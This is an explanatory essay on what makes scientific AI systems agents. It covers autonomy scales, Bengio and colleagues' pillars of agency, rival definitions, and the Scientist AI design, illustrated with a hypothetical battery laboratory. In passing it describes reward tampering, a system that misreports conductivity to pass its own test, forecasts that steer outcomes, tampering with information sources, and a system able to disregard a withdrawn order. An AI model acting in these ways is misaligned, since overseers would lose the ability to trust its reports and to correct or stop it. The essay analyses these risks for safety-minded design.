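# Self-directed research agendas and agency in scientific AI

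## Research decisions and what makes a system an agent

An AI scientist is a computer system that carries out several steps of research with little human help. It may form a hypothesis, run an experiment, analyse the data and write up the result, and the experiment may be a program on a server or a physical procedure that a robot performs. The ambition is decades older than today's language models. At Stanford in the 1960s and 1970s, the DENDRAL project inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. In the 2000s the robot Adam selected and ran its own experiments on the genes of baker's yeast. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. (Ross King's own group built Adam.)

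Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, have since widened the range of research decisions that machines make. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, carries machine-learning research from idea through code and analysis to a manuscript and a simulated peer review. Robin, a system for biology, generates hypotheses, proposes experiments and interprets the resulting data. In nearly all of this work, people chose what the machine should work on. King writes that present systems rarely "decide independently which scientific problems are important".

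Suppose a system did decide that, and also divided up its own experiments and kept a programme going for months. One worry is that it would then be an agent with open-ended goals, meaning goals that no finite result completes, and would have reasons to seek more money, computing power and laboratory time than people had given it. Judging that worry requires a list of the decisions that research involves, since a machine can take over some and leave the rest, and a definition of agency that means more than "does a lot without help".

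### The decisions in a research programme

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three decisions: setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it, and selecting which outputs to report. In well-known demonstrations, people still made some of these decisions. The AI Scientist worked inside a subfield of machine learning that its user had specified. Jr. AI Scientist starts from a baseline paper that a person provides, and the AI co-scientist, a system for generating and ranking hypotheses, works on research goals that scientists set. A successor to the first system, The AI Scientist-v2, had one of three generated papers score above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Its developers had picked the most promising complete output for submission, so the submitted papers are weak evidence of how often the system produces something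 worse.

Fujimura then let the agent choose the research question. A person wrote one or two sentences setting the area (societal problems that researchers can study with open data), and a general-purpose coding agent wrote its own candidate questions and picked one. Fujimura reported all five runs of the frozen system. A person still set the limits on time, computing and spending. The agent had 12 hours to produce a first draft and 2 more to answer a review, with 10 GiB of storage and at most two experiments running at a time, each for up to 30 minutes. It could spend up to 20 US dollars on an outside model that criticised the candidate questions.

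Those limits point to decisions that Fujimura's split leaves out, which become prominent when the work extends beyond a single study. One is which subsidiary questions to ask. King observes that one experiment rarely tests a major hypothesis. Testing such a hypothesis usually takes a sequence of measurements, controls, replications and revisions, and somebody has to break it into smaller claims and decide which to test first. A negative result may refute one of those claims without refuting the broader mechanism.

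Another research decision is how to allocate experiments. King wants a portfolio that includes both conservative and radical hypotheses, because a conservative hypothesis may be likely but unimportant, and a radical one unlikely but transformative. Choosing the balance requires a judgement about the programme's purpose, which can't be made from the data alone.

Deciding when to stop is also separate from setting objectives. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, a system with three modes that differ in how much people intervene. In "co-pilot" mode, scientists accept or revise each new objective the software proposes. In "semi-pilot" mode, the software sets objectives and optimises towards them, while scientists read the progress reports and guide the decision to continue, stop or change direction. In "autopilot" mode, nobody intervenes.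 The semi-pilot mode shows that people can let software set the objectives and still influence when the work stops.

Researchers decide which area to work in, which specific question to ask, which subsidiary questions to pursue, how to allocate experiments, when to stop, and which results to report. The middle decisions make up the research agenda, an ordered set of questions with the time, money and experiments given to each.

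Laboratory work involves further, lower-level choices. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six tasks that a laboratory can delegate to a machine: getting the sample to the instrument, preparing it, selecting the next experiment, deciding how to measure, interpreting the signal, and confirming the finding. They leave out the scientific objective, which they treat as an input that a person or an institution specifies. They also stress that the six tasks are not successive levels. A scripted platform can prepare and measure samples while a person picks every experiment, and an optimisation program can pick every experiment while a person mixes the powders. Higher-level decisions can be divided too, so a machine could choose the question without controlling the budget, or the reverse.

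Suppose an AI system runs a laboratory that works on solid-state battery electrolytes, solid materials that carry ions between a battery's electrodes in place of the usual liquid, and the laboratory can do 100 synthesis runs a quarter. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same field as its test case, because no single quantity that a computer can readily calculate captures everything a working battery needs. A quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. The laboratory has to ration its synthesis runs because they supply the real evidence. The table shows what each research decision would involve in this laboratory.

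| Decision | In the hypothetical battery laboratory |
|---|---|
| Area | Solid electrolytes, or electrodes, or recycling |
| Specific question | How to raise ionic conductivity, or how to keep the electrolyte stable where it touches the electrode |
| Subsidiary questions | Whether a surprising conductivity reading reflects the material or only the shape of the sample |
| Allocation | How many of the 100 runs go to familiar compounds, to unfamiliar chemistries and to repeats |
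| Stopping | Whether to drop a family of compounds after 30 runs that yielded impure material |
| Reporting | Whether the write-up includes the failed runs |

The choice of question matters more than its single row suggests. Bisht and colleagues point to MatterGen, a model that generates candidate inorganic materials with whatever property its user specifies. The user can target conductivity, interface stability or ease of manufacture, but has to judge which of them is holding the field back. If the user picks conductivity, all 100 runs will target conductivity, however well the machine chooses them.

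### King's scale of autonomy

King proposes a single scale, from 0 to 5, that records how far people intervene in the scientific process.

| Level | What the system does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs calculations or searches on explicit request | Question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | The task, its inputs and the reading of the result |
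| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | The programme, with repeated intervention |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model within a predefined question | The objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions, tests hypotheses and communicates conclusions within a broad human-defined domain | High-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
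| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and runs extended programmes | Nothing within the discovery process itself |

At level 3, the people in the battery laboratory would tell the system to raise conductivity, list the precursors and furnace temperatures it may use, and let it pick the runs. At level 4, they would ask for better solid electrolytes, grant the 100 runs, and set safety limits and a review date. The system might then conclude that interface stability is the real obstacle, divide that problem into parts, and spend 70 runs on it. A level 5 system could conclude that solid electrolytes are the wrong thing to work on.

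Moving from level 4 to level 5 gives a system more authority and also calls for new skills. King thinks that higher autonomy will require systems that can change how they represent a problem, invent new kinds of experiment, recognise when an instrument is inadequate, and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment. But a system can have the authority without the skills, since a laboratory could let a mediocre system choose which problems to work on. King notes that a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work, and that a level 3 system may make an important discovery. He therefore wants developers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk.

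The line between the two top levels is also blurry, because what counts as "subsidiary" depends on how wide the domain is. A system that picks questions about solid electrolytes is clearly at level 4. If the domain widens to energy storage, and then to any societal problem with open data, the human eventually contributes little more than a one-sentence brief and a budget. Fujimura's agent received an area about that wide, but its runs fall short of level 4 in another respect, since a 14-hour study can hardly be called a research programme.

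Other scales use different criteria. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has levels L0 to L4 and sorts systems largely by who has to check the results. If people must routinely verify the output, a system stays at L2 however many stages of research it links together. The AI Scientist and its successor are both at L2. The survey rightly warns that covering many stages can be mistaken for autonomy. A program that goes from literature search to finished manuscript can look very independent even when people still have to decide whether the manuscript is correct.

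*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) has only three levels. At the highest, which is close to King's level 4, the AI conducts the entire discovery cycle while people set broad research directions and evaluate what it finds. "Full" autonomy can therefore include a human problem-setter in one scheme and exclude one in another, so claims that a system is fully autonomous mean little until the speaker names the scheme. The survey also gives its top-level system a goal, which is to maximise some measure of cumulative scientific usefulness in an open-ended loop. A scale of human involvement doesn't capture such a goal because it only describes who does which task.

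### What makes a system an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, and defines agency to specify what that system lacks. It defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals, and treats agency as a matter of degree along three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

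Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances, because they cannot act on the world. For the battery system, affordances would include heating a furnace, running code, ordering reagents and sending email. It is hard to build a useful machine without any. Bengio and colleagues note that even a program on a sealed computer has some, because it can influence the people who read its output, and that an internet connection greatly widens the range. Intelligence covers knowledge, efficient use of memory, and the ability to reason from what is known.

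Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one state of its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. That preference is arbitrary, in that no observation of the board could show that winning is the correct thing to want, and the same methods could produce a program that tries to lose.

A classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories, makes the contrast. If its training rewards it only for giving accurate probabilities, it has no preference among the answers. If its designers count one category twice, it does. Bengio and colleagues give this example in words, and the arithmetic behind it is short. Let *q* be the true probability that a case belongs to category A and *p* the probability that the classifier reports. Ordinary training minimises

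−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = *q*, so the best report is the true one. Doubling the weight on A turns the first term into −2*q* log *p*, and the minimum moves to *p* = 2*q*/(1 + *q*). Where the evidence supports 50 per cent, the classifier now reports about 67. Something other than evidence has entered the answer. The bias is a very thin sort of goal, and a classifier with no actions beyond printing a number can do little with it, which is why the other two pillars matter.

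Whether a language model is goal-directed depends on its training and on the software around it. Bengio and colleagues hold that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Without this further training, a model can still serve as a goal-directed component if the surrounding software writes a goal into its input at every step, because the model then produces what a person with that goal would plausibly have written.

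Persistent state is memory that carries aims or plans from one step of work to the next. Bengio and colleagues argue that because a goal involves an arbitrary choice of what to value, an agent must keep track of that choice in order to pursue it. A system that forgets how well a compound conducts can look up the figure in its data or measure it again, but if it forgets that its goal was to find conductive compounds, it can't recover that goal from the data.

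The state can also be outside the model, however. In a chess network the preference for winning is in the fixed weights, while in the language-model case it is in the text that the software keeps supplying. Wiping a model's memory therefore removes persistence only if nothing outside the model restores it. Bengio and colleagues want each query to their system to start fresh, and they warn that feeding its outputs and new observations into the next query would turn it into an agent.

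Bisht and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. They think autonomous discovery requires a persistent state that carries both beliefs and shifting objectives through an investigation. For example, a record that the last eight garnet samples came out impure is a belief, while a record that the laboratory is now trying to beat its own best conductivity is an objective. King's proposed "scientific memory" holds many beliefs of this kind, including negative results and unresolved disagreements. Only an objective supplies the arbitrary choice that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, although they would prefer that their own system keep neither beliefs nor objectives between queries.

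They also claim that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of them would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. They base this claim on an analysis of what the dangers consist of and offer no experiment to support it. Each pillar is a matter of degree, so "removing" one will usually mean reducing it. Their own design restricts both goal-directedness and affordances in case one restriction fails.

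### Agency, autonomy and capability

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where an intention is any impetus for action. Their example of autonomy without much agency is a program whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background, doing large volumes of sums without supervision, but it can affect almost nothing.

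As an example of agency without much autonomy, they describe an agent that has many tools and deliberately asks its user for feedback before continuing. Such a system in the battery laboratory might aim to find a better electrolyte and have access to the furnace and the purchasing account, but still wait for a signature before each of its 100 runs.

A system can be highly capable, in the sense of performing well, with little agency or autonomy. AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their sequences, and its developers' database offers predictions for more than 200 million of them. It solves the problem it was built for and takes no actions in a laboratory. Feng and colleagues stress that developers can require even a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action. They treat autonomy as a design decision and define five levels of it by the user's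 role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

Their use of "agency" emphasizes the range of tools a system has, which is the affordances pillar. Bengio and colleagues also consider what the system prefers. The difference matters for research because a laboratory that moves its AI from level 3 to level 4 has increased the system's autonomy but may not have given it any preferences.

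### A safeguard or a handicap

Researchers disagree about whether having humans choose the problems protects us or holds AI scientists back. Bengio and colleagues hold that research can do without agency. An AI can weigh competing theories and suggest informative experiments while humans carry them out, so the purpose of the work stays with people. Bisht and colleagues consider dependence on outside problem selection a shortcoming that developers should train out of AI scientists, though they also think that choosing problems takes judgement that resists formal specification and that current systems lack. Competition complicates both positions, since Bengio and colleagues themselves expect rivalry between companies and between countries to favour more agentic and autonomous AI. The disagreement depends partly on how much discovery is lost by keeping humans in this role, and partly on whether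 a system can be skilled at choosing questions without having particular goals of its own. In the battery laboratory, a person who insists on studying conductivity may waste a quarter's 100 runs if the real obstacle is the interface, but that person can also refuse when the system requests 1,000.

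## Which parts of research autonomy add agency

A research system that "chooses its own questions" may only list them, or it may also rank them, settle on one and stick to it for a year. These are separate abilities that developers can add one at a time. The table below lists eight. Each row compares two versions of the battery laboratory's system that differ only in the component named. The laboratory still has 100 synthesis runs a quarter. The last column gives the pillar of agency, as Bengio and colleagues define it, that the component raises.

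| Component | Version without it | Version with it | Pillar it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing questions | Staff write the questions | A random generator pairs a compound with a property and prints the result | None |
| Ranking questions | The random generator | A stateless ranker scores 50 questions, prints them in order and keeps no record | Intelligence; goal-directedness if the scores contain a preference |
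| Committing to a question | The head of the laboratory picks from the ranker's list | Staff must study whatever comes first | Affordances |
| Allocating experiments | Staff divide up the 100 runs | The system divides them up | Intelligence, and affordances slightly |
| Acting on the world | Staff run the furnace | The system runs the furnace | Affordances |
| Keeping a programme in memory | The stateless ranker | The same ranker reads and updates a file that states its programme | Goal-directedness |
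| Judging its own success | An outside laboratory tests the samples against a written threshold | The system decides whether it has answered the question | Goal-directedness |
| Controlling its budget | The system has 100 runs and no way to get more | The system can buy runs | Affordances |

### Proposing and ranking questions

Suppose the random generator combines one of 200 compounds with one of 10 properties, so it is equally likely to print any of 2,000 questions. Occasionally it will print the best question in the field. This kind of luck is well illustrated by an example in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), in which a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

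Good proposals take knowledge. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson linked separate bodies of literature on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to form a hypothesis connecting fish oil with the disorder, which no publication had done directly. A program that searched for such gaps in the electrolyte literature would generate far better questions than the random generator. It would be more intelligent but have no more reason to want one answer than another.

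Ranking is harder to classify. Suppose the ranker estimates a 60 per cent chance that a quarter's work will raise conductivity, and a 30 per cent chance that it will stabilise the interface between electrolyte and electrode. Evidence can correct both estimates, but to rank the questions, the ranker also needs a value for each success. If they are worth the same, conductivity comes first, by 0.6 to 0.3. If a stable interface is worth three times as much, the interface comes first, by 0.9 to 0.6. That factor of three depends partly on facts, such as how many prototype cells fail at the interface, and partly on what people want from batteries, which synthesis runs can't measure. King thinks that people are still better than machines at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. In this example, the percentages represent tractability and the factor of three represents importance.

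Whose preference the factor expresses depends on where it comes from. If the head of the laboratory enters it with each request, the preference is theirs and the ranker only does the arithmetic. If the ranker learned it by training on what human raters approved of, the factor is in the ranker's weights, the numbers that training sets, and the ranker is slightly goal-directed even though it keeps no record of any request. "Stateless" is somewhat misleading for such a ranker, because its weights carry over from one request to the next.

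### Commitment and memory

A system whose first choice the staff must follow has more affordances than one whose list the head of the laboratory can ignore, but it still can't commit to a question as a scientist can. Suppose 30 runs on a garnet, one family of solid electrolytes, produce impure samples. A stateless system that receives these results with its next request ranks the candidates again from scratch, and the garnet may drop to tenth place. If the results had been good, the garnet would have stayed first and the system would have seemed committed to it, though only the data would have kept it there.

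If the system has a file recording that the laboratory will stay with garnets until run 60, its earlier choice becomes a reason for its next one. Staying with garnets may be wise, since a difficult material can fail many times before it works, or it may waste another 30 runs. Either way, the file holds a commitment that the data do not contain, which is why Bengio and colleagues connect goal-directedness with persistent state.

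Other writers give memory less prominence. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews 21 works on what makes AI agentic and notes that only one author uses the term "temporal coherence", a recent label for the memory of such systems. Others discuss memory under headings such as learning from past interactions. A system can also act without memory. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat, whose memoryless policy turns the present temperature directly into an action. On this view, such a policy does not adapt, and a system must adapt to keep serving its goal when the link between its actions and their outcomes changes.

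A ban on memory between requests also has a large loophole, because a single request can last a long time. Fujimura's agent picked its own research question and kept to it through a session of up to 14 hours. A system that starts fresh with every request could pursue one aim for a month if the request ran that long. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a hidden agent might reconstruct its situation from clues in the question. So a rule against memory needs a limit on the length of each request and some control over what goes into it.

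### Acting through staff, furnaces and money

When staff have fixed the question, dividing up the runs mostly means working out which samples would be most informative. This needs intelligence, and the literature on experimental design discusses whether it also needs a goal. But a system that divides runs between two questions, giving 70 to the interface and 30 to conductivity, has ranked the questions, and it needs a factor like the one above to do so.

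Control of the furnace clearly raises affordances, but how much depends on how the staff behave. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades efficacy, an agent's ability to affect its environment, from 0 to 5. The grade depends on how much the agent can change and whether it acts in a simulation, in the real world through people, or directly on physical things. A system with a small set of actions gets a 2 if it works through people and a 3 if it works on physical things. But a system with substantial influence through people also gets a 3. If the staff investigate every question the system picks, not controlling the furnace doesn't restrain it much. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) draws a related contrast between chatbots, which often cause harm when a user acts on their output, and agentic systems, which can cause it directly.

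A ranker that only makes forecasts can still steer the laboratory. Suppose garnets and sulfides, two families of electrolyte, each have a 50 per cent chance of success if they get 80 of the 100 runs, and a 10 per cent chance if they get 20. The laboratory gives 80 runs to whichever family the ranker rates higher. If the ranker forecasts 50 per cent for garnets and 10 per cent for sulfides, garnets get the 80 runs and both forecasts are correct. The opposite forecasts would also have been correct. Because the two pairs of forecasts are equally accurate, something else in the ranker determines which pair it makes, and therefore which family gets more runs.

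Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem for any AI that answers questions, even one that aims only to predict correctly. They consider it worse in an AI that maximises its long-term accuracy, because that AI could do well by making the world more predictable. In the laboratory, such a ranker would favour materials whose results are easy to predict. The researchers propose asking the AI about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no effect. Staff would ask how likely each family is to succeed if it gets 50 runs regardless of the ranking, which is a question with a single right answer.

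Money is the most general affordance in the table, because the system can use it to buy computing time, access to another laboratory's instruments or extra staff. A fixed allowance of 100 runs limits what the system can do in pursuit of any goal. Whether it would have reasons to exceed that limit depends on the goal, and having a budget doesn't by itself give the system a goal.

### Unsupervised work and self-judged success

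In the last two cases, people set the question. Staff ask for a garnet whose conductivity exceeds a written threshold, hand over the furnace and the 100 runs, and come back after a month.

Feng and colleagues would say that leaving the system alone raises its autonomy without changing its agency. They take one example agent through all five of their levels with the same model, tools and user request, varying only how much the user takes part. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) instead count acting without a person in the loop as one of the characteristics that increase agency, though not as enough alone. They describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots work strictly inside a factory and affect only the product they are making. A furnace that repeats a scripted schedule for a month resembles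 those robots much more than a system that has to work out for itself how to raise conductivity does.

In this version an outside laboratory tests the final sample, so the system doesn't judge its own success. Letting it read the meter and compare the figure with the staff's threshold would change little, because the standard would still be theirs. Giving it authority over the standard would be a larger step. The system might then report the conductivity inside the crystal grains but leave out the resistance at their boundaries, and so pass a test that the whole sample would fail. In the extreme form of this, which Bengio and colleagues call reward tampering, an AI takes control of the mechanism that rewards it. They cite a leading developer's observation of unsuccessful attempts by one model.

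A system can also raise its standard for success each time it meets the old one. This turns a bounded task into an open-ended goal, even though people chose the question and never changed it. Software already has some of this authority. In the autopilot mode of SAGA, the goal-evolving research system, the program sets each new objective and nobody reviews it. The table lists self-judged success under goal-directedness because the outcome the system works towards then depends on its own state, and people can no longer infer it from the question they asked.

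### Rival accounts of agency

The pillars are one account among several, and the accounts differ most where the system does least.

The oldest of these accounts is about prediction. Dennett (1981), in *True believers*, argued that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. It doesn't help predict the random generator's output, but it works rather well on a ranker built from a language model, because the best way to guess the ranker's list is to ask what a sensible electrochemist would put first.

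*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues for a stricter test for taking the intentional stance. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. "It wants food" unifies them. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so "it wants the room warmer" adds nothing to the wiring diagram. By that standard, a ranker that sorts a column of numbers is like the thermostat. The system with a month of unsupervised work is more like the animal, since it might change the precursors one day and the furnace temperature the next, and the goal of improving conductivity unifies these actions.

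Kenton and colleagues replace prediction with an experiment. In their definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, once those actions began to have different effects. They illustrate it with a mouse on a row of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle, goes where it intends with probability 0.75, and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability

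0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter swaps the odds for the cheese and the mouse can learn of it, the mouse will start going left. Its choice depends on what the choice leads to. A thermostat that somebody has wired to a cooler goes on switching the cooler on in a cold room, so by itself it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers does count as one, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently.

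Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination: how far a system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), how directly it affects the world, how far it acts as if designed for a quantifiable objective, and how far it plans over the long term. *The AI Agent Index* treats the same four as the source of the new risks of agentic systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use degrees, profiling an agent on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of the goals it can handle, and generality (the range of tasks it can do).

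The next table applies these definitions to the laboratory's systems. The system that "picks questions, runs nothing" is the one without memory whose first choice the staff must follow.

| System | Bengio and colleagues | Dennett | Kenton and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random question generator | No | No | No | Almost no agency | No goal, so not an agent |
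| Stateless ranker | Not if it only reports probabilities | Weakly | Not by itself | Some agency | A weak agent that acts through people |
| Picks questions, runs nothing | Weakly, if the values behind its choice are in its weights | Weakly | Not by itself | Some agency, with more direct impact | A weak agent with more efficacy |
| Ranker with a standing programme | Yes, with narrow affordances | Yes | Yes, if it tracks what its rankings lead to | More agency, through planning | An agent with more complex goals |
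| Human-set question, one month unsupervised | Yes, strongly | Yes | Yes, if it replans when conditions change | High on all four | High autonomy and complex goals |

On every account, there is a good deal of agency in the last row, where a person chose the question. The accounts disagree about the stateless ranker, and the disagreement is about more than wording.

Bengio and colleagues say that a system trained only for accurate probabilities has no goal. Chan and colleagues would count the same ranker as somewhat goal-directed, because predictive accuracy is a quantifiable objective. They would also credit it with some long-term planning if it forecasts which question will yield results in ten years, since their definition includes making predictions over a long time horizon. This seems too generous, because a climate model makes predictions a century ahead without planning anything. But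 Chan and colleagues stress that the characteristics matter most in combination, and a forecast that affects the world only when a person acts on it lacks the directness that would make the long horizon worrying.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are closer to Chan, but for a different reason. Their worked example most like the ranker is ChatGPT-3.5 as a stand-alone chatbot. They give it a middling grade for goal complexity because it responds sensibly to complicated requests, though the goals in those requests are the users'. Their scale therefore measures how complex a goal a system can handle, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to know whether the system has a goal of its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do hedge by calling their four examples agents or "proto-agents".

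An advantage of Kenton's definition is that the laboratory can test its ranker against it. Staff could tell the ranker that the laboratory will now study whichever question comes last on the list. A ranker that only estimates prospects would produce the same list as before. If it reversed the list so that the question it ranked highest still got the runs, it would be using the list as a means to an end. A language model's result would need careful interpretation, since the model might reverse the list simply to help the staff get what it inferred they wanted, though even then it would be responding to consequences.

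The same definition can give a different verdict when applied to the process that trained the ranker. Kenton and colleagues generally don't regard a fixed policy learned through reinforcement learning as an agent, but they count the whole training process as one. If developers train the ranker on an archive of past experiments, changing how the laboratory uses its rankings would not change the archive, so training would yield the same ranker. If they instead reward the ranker whenever the laboratory's batteries improve after following its advice, a change in how the laboratory uses the rankings would lead training to produce different ones. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view by different reasoning, which is why they want a fixed training objective with no feedback from the real world. The two accounts largely agree about the stateless ranker once its training is known.

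For Bengio and colleagues, the important entry in the programme file is the aim, but for Kenton and colleagues it would be the record of what the laboratory did after each ranking, because a system has to learn that the consequences have changed before it can respond to them. If the file held only the aim, the ranker would be persistent but rigid. It could use the record to detect that staff always ignore the fifth item, but without an aim it would have no reason to change its ranking.

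### Does choosing the question make the system an agent?

The idea that setting one's own research agenda adds agency has some support. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a 1997 definition by Franklin and Graesser, in which an autonomous agent acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda" and to affect what it will sense in the future. This fairly describes a scientist who picks a question and then designs experiments to get the observations that would answer it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give their highest grade of goal complexity only to systems that can generate their own goals without limit.

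In the other accounts, it doesn't matter where a goal came from. Chan and colleagues define underspecification in terms of a goal that operators or designers provide. Kenton and colleagues count a firm that sets prices to maximise profit as an agent, whoever gave it that aim. Bengio and colleagues treat a language model as a goal-directed component even when a person has written the goal into its input.

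The rival claim is that persistence and self-judged success together add most of the agency, and the same laboratory example can test it. Suppose one system has no memory and picks a new question each quarter, and an outside laboratory tests its results. A second system works unsupervised for a month on a question people chose, with the authority to decide when it has finished. Halfway through, the head of the laboratory withdraws both questions. The first system carries nothing over and outputs a new choice at the next request. Only the second system is in a position to disregard the order and continue, even though people chose its question, because it has a stored unfinished aim, a record of what has worked, a furnace and its own standard for success. The example doesn't show that it would disregard the order, only that it could.

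Persistence and self-judgement are not enough for agency either. A small program could log a furnace's temperature each night, mark the night a success or failure against a target, and reset the target if the average drifts. It would keep a programme of work in memory and judge itself by a standard it can change, but it would have about as much agency as a thermostat. The claim that persistence and self-judgement add agency holds only for systems that already have considerable intelligence and affordances. With that restriction, it fits the cases better than the claim that choosing questions adds agency. A capable system that works for months on questions chosen by laboratory staff, and decides when it has answered them, probably has more agency than a memoryless system that chooses its own questions but leaves staff to check the results.

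The two claims are also harder to separate in practice, because a broad request forces a system to choose questions. In Feng's example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At the middle level of autonomy, the agent reads the literature, writes its own research questions and shows them to the user. Similarly, a system that works for a month on "find a better solid electrolyte" will have to decide whether to use its runs to study conductivity or the interface. Whether this counts as choosing the question or choosing the means depends on how broad the request was.

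Letting an AI system choose research questions can matter even when it adds almost no agency. If 1,000 laboratories used the same memoryless system to pick their questions, a slight preference for garnets in its weights would lead most of them to study garnets, quarter after quarter. The field would have handed its research agenda to the system, even though no copy would have a plan or a memory, or count as an agent under Kenton's test.

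## Choosing experiments without pursuing a goal

A memoryless system with very little agency can give a laboratory a list of questions. A research programme also requires deciding what to do next in light of the last result. Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI partly to show that a machine can do this without pursuing a goal.

### From theories to experiments

In the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories that could explain a body of data and weights each one by how probable the data would be if the theory were true, multiplied by a prior probability that favours short theories. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory that takes 10 more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable.

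The second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that answers questions with probabilities. It takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions instead of relying only on the best theory. Suppose half the weight is on theories in which a new furnace recipe is harmless, and half on theories in which it gives off toxic gas. The inference machine should give a 50 per cent chance of toxic gas. A model that had settled on one theory in which the recipe is harmless would predict no danger, although the data support both kinds of theory equally well.

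Neither part keeps a memory between queries, so the laboratory's records serve as the programme's memory. Staff add each result to the data, the weights on the theories shift, and the next round of suggestions uses the new weights. Another copy of Scientist AI screens the suggested experiments for danger before people carry them out.

So far this is mostly a plan. Bengio and colleagues want to train the two parts with a family of methods called generative flow networks, which learn to produce candidates in proportion to a score. They acknowledge that researchers have used these methods only to infer short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than today's largest models.

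### Expected information gain

The 2025 proposal calls an experiment informative if it is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. It explains this without equations, but the idea has a standard formula:

EIG(e) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | result of e)]

Here θ is the thing to be learned, *e* is an experiment, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. E is an average over the experiment's possible results, each weighted by its probability under current beliefs. Expected information gain is therefore the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected to remain after the experiment.

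Suppose the battery laboratory has a garnet pellet that conducts badly. One theory blames the crystal itself, and the other blames the boundaries between its grains. At even odds, the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. The laboratory could make ten pellets with different grain sizes and compare them, which would point to the correct theory 90 per cent of the time. After this test, whichever theory it favours has a probability of 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is

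−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The test therefore gives about 0.53 bits of information. A rougher test, comparing only two pellets, might be right 70 per cent of the time. It would leave 0.88 bits of uncertainty and so give only about 0.12 bits, and a test that is right half the time would give none.

Scientist AI would reach the same figures by simulation. It would pick a candidate experiment, draw a theory according to the weights, and draw a result that the theory predicts. Then it would divide the result's probability under that theory by its average probability across the weighted theories, and take the logarithm. For the ten-pellet test, 90 per cent of the draws give log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.85, and the other 10 per cent give log₂(0.1/0.5), about −2.32, so the average is 0.53. Bengio and colleagues would train one network to estimate this average and another to generate experiments,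 proposing more informative ones more often. If the probability of proposing an experiment were strictly proportional to its information gain, the generator would suggest the ten-pellet test about 82 per cent of the time and the two-pellet test about 18 per cent.

The ten-pellet test scores 0.53 bits whichever theory is true, so the ranking doesn't favor either theory. It does favor learning over not learning, and a system that acted on this preference might find ways to cheat. Bengio and colleagues expect that an AI designing experiments could try to tamper with its sources of information. They would rule out experiments that do this, and have the AI reason about a hypothetical world that doesn't contain its own computations. The generator's training score also comes from simulated results, so the generator can't raise it during training by changing anything in the real laboratory. This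 leaves the system with at most a minimal goal, like that of the classifier that counts one category twice.

### What the formula leaves to people

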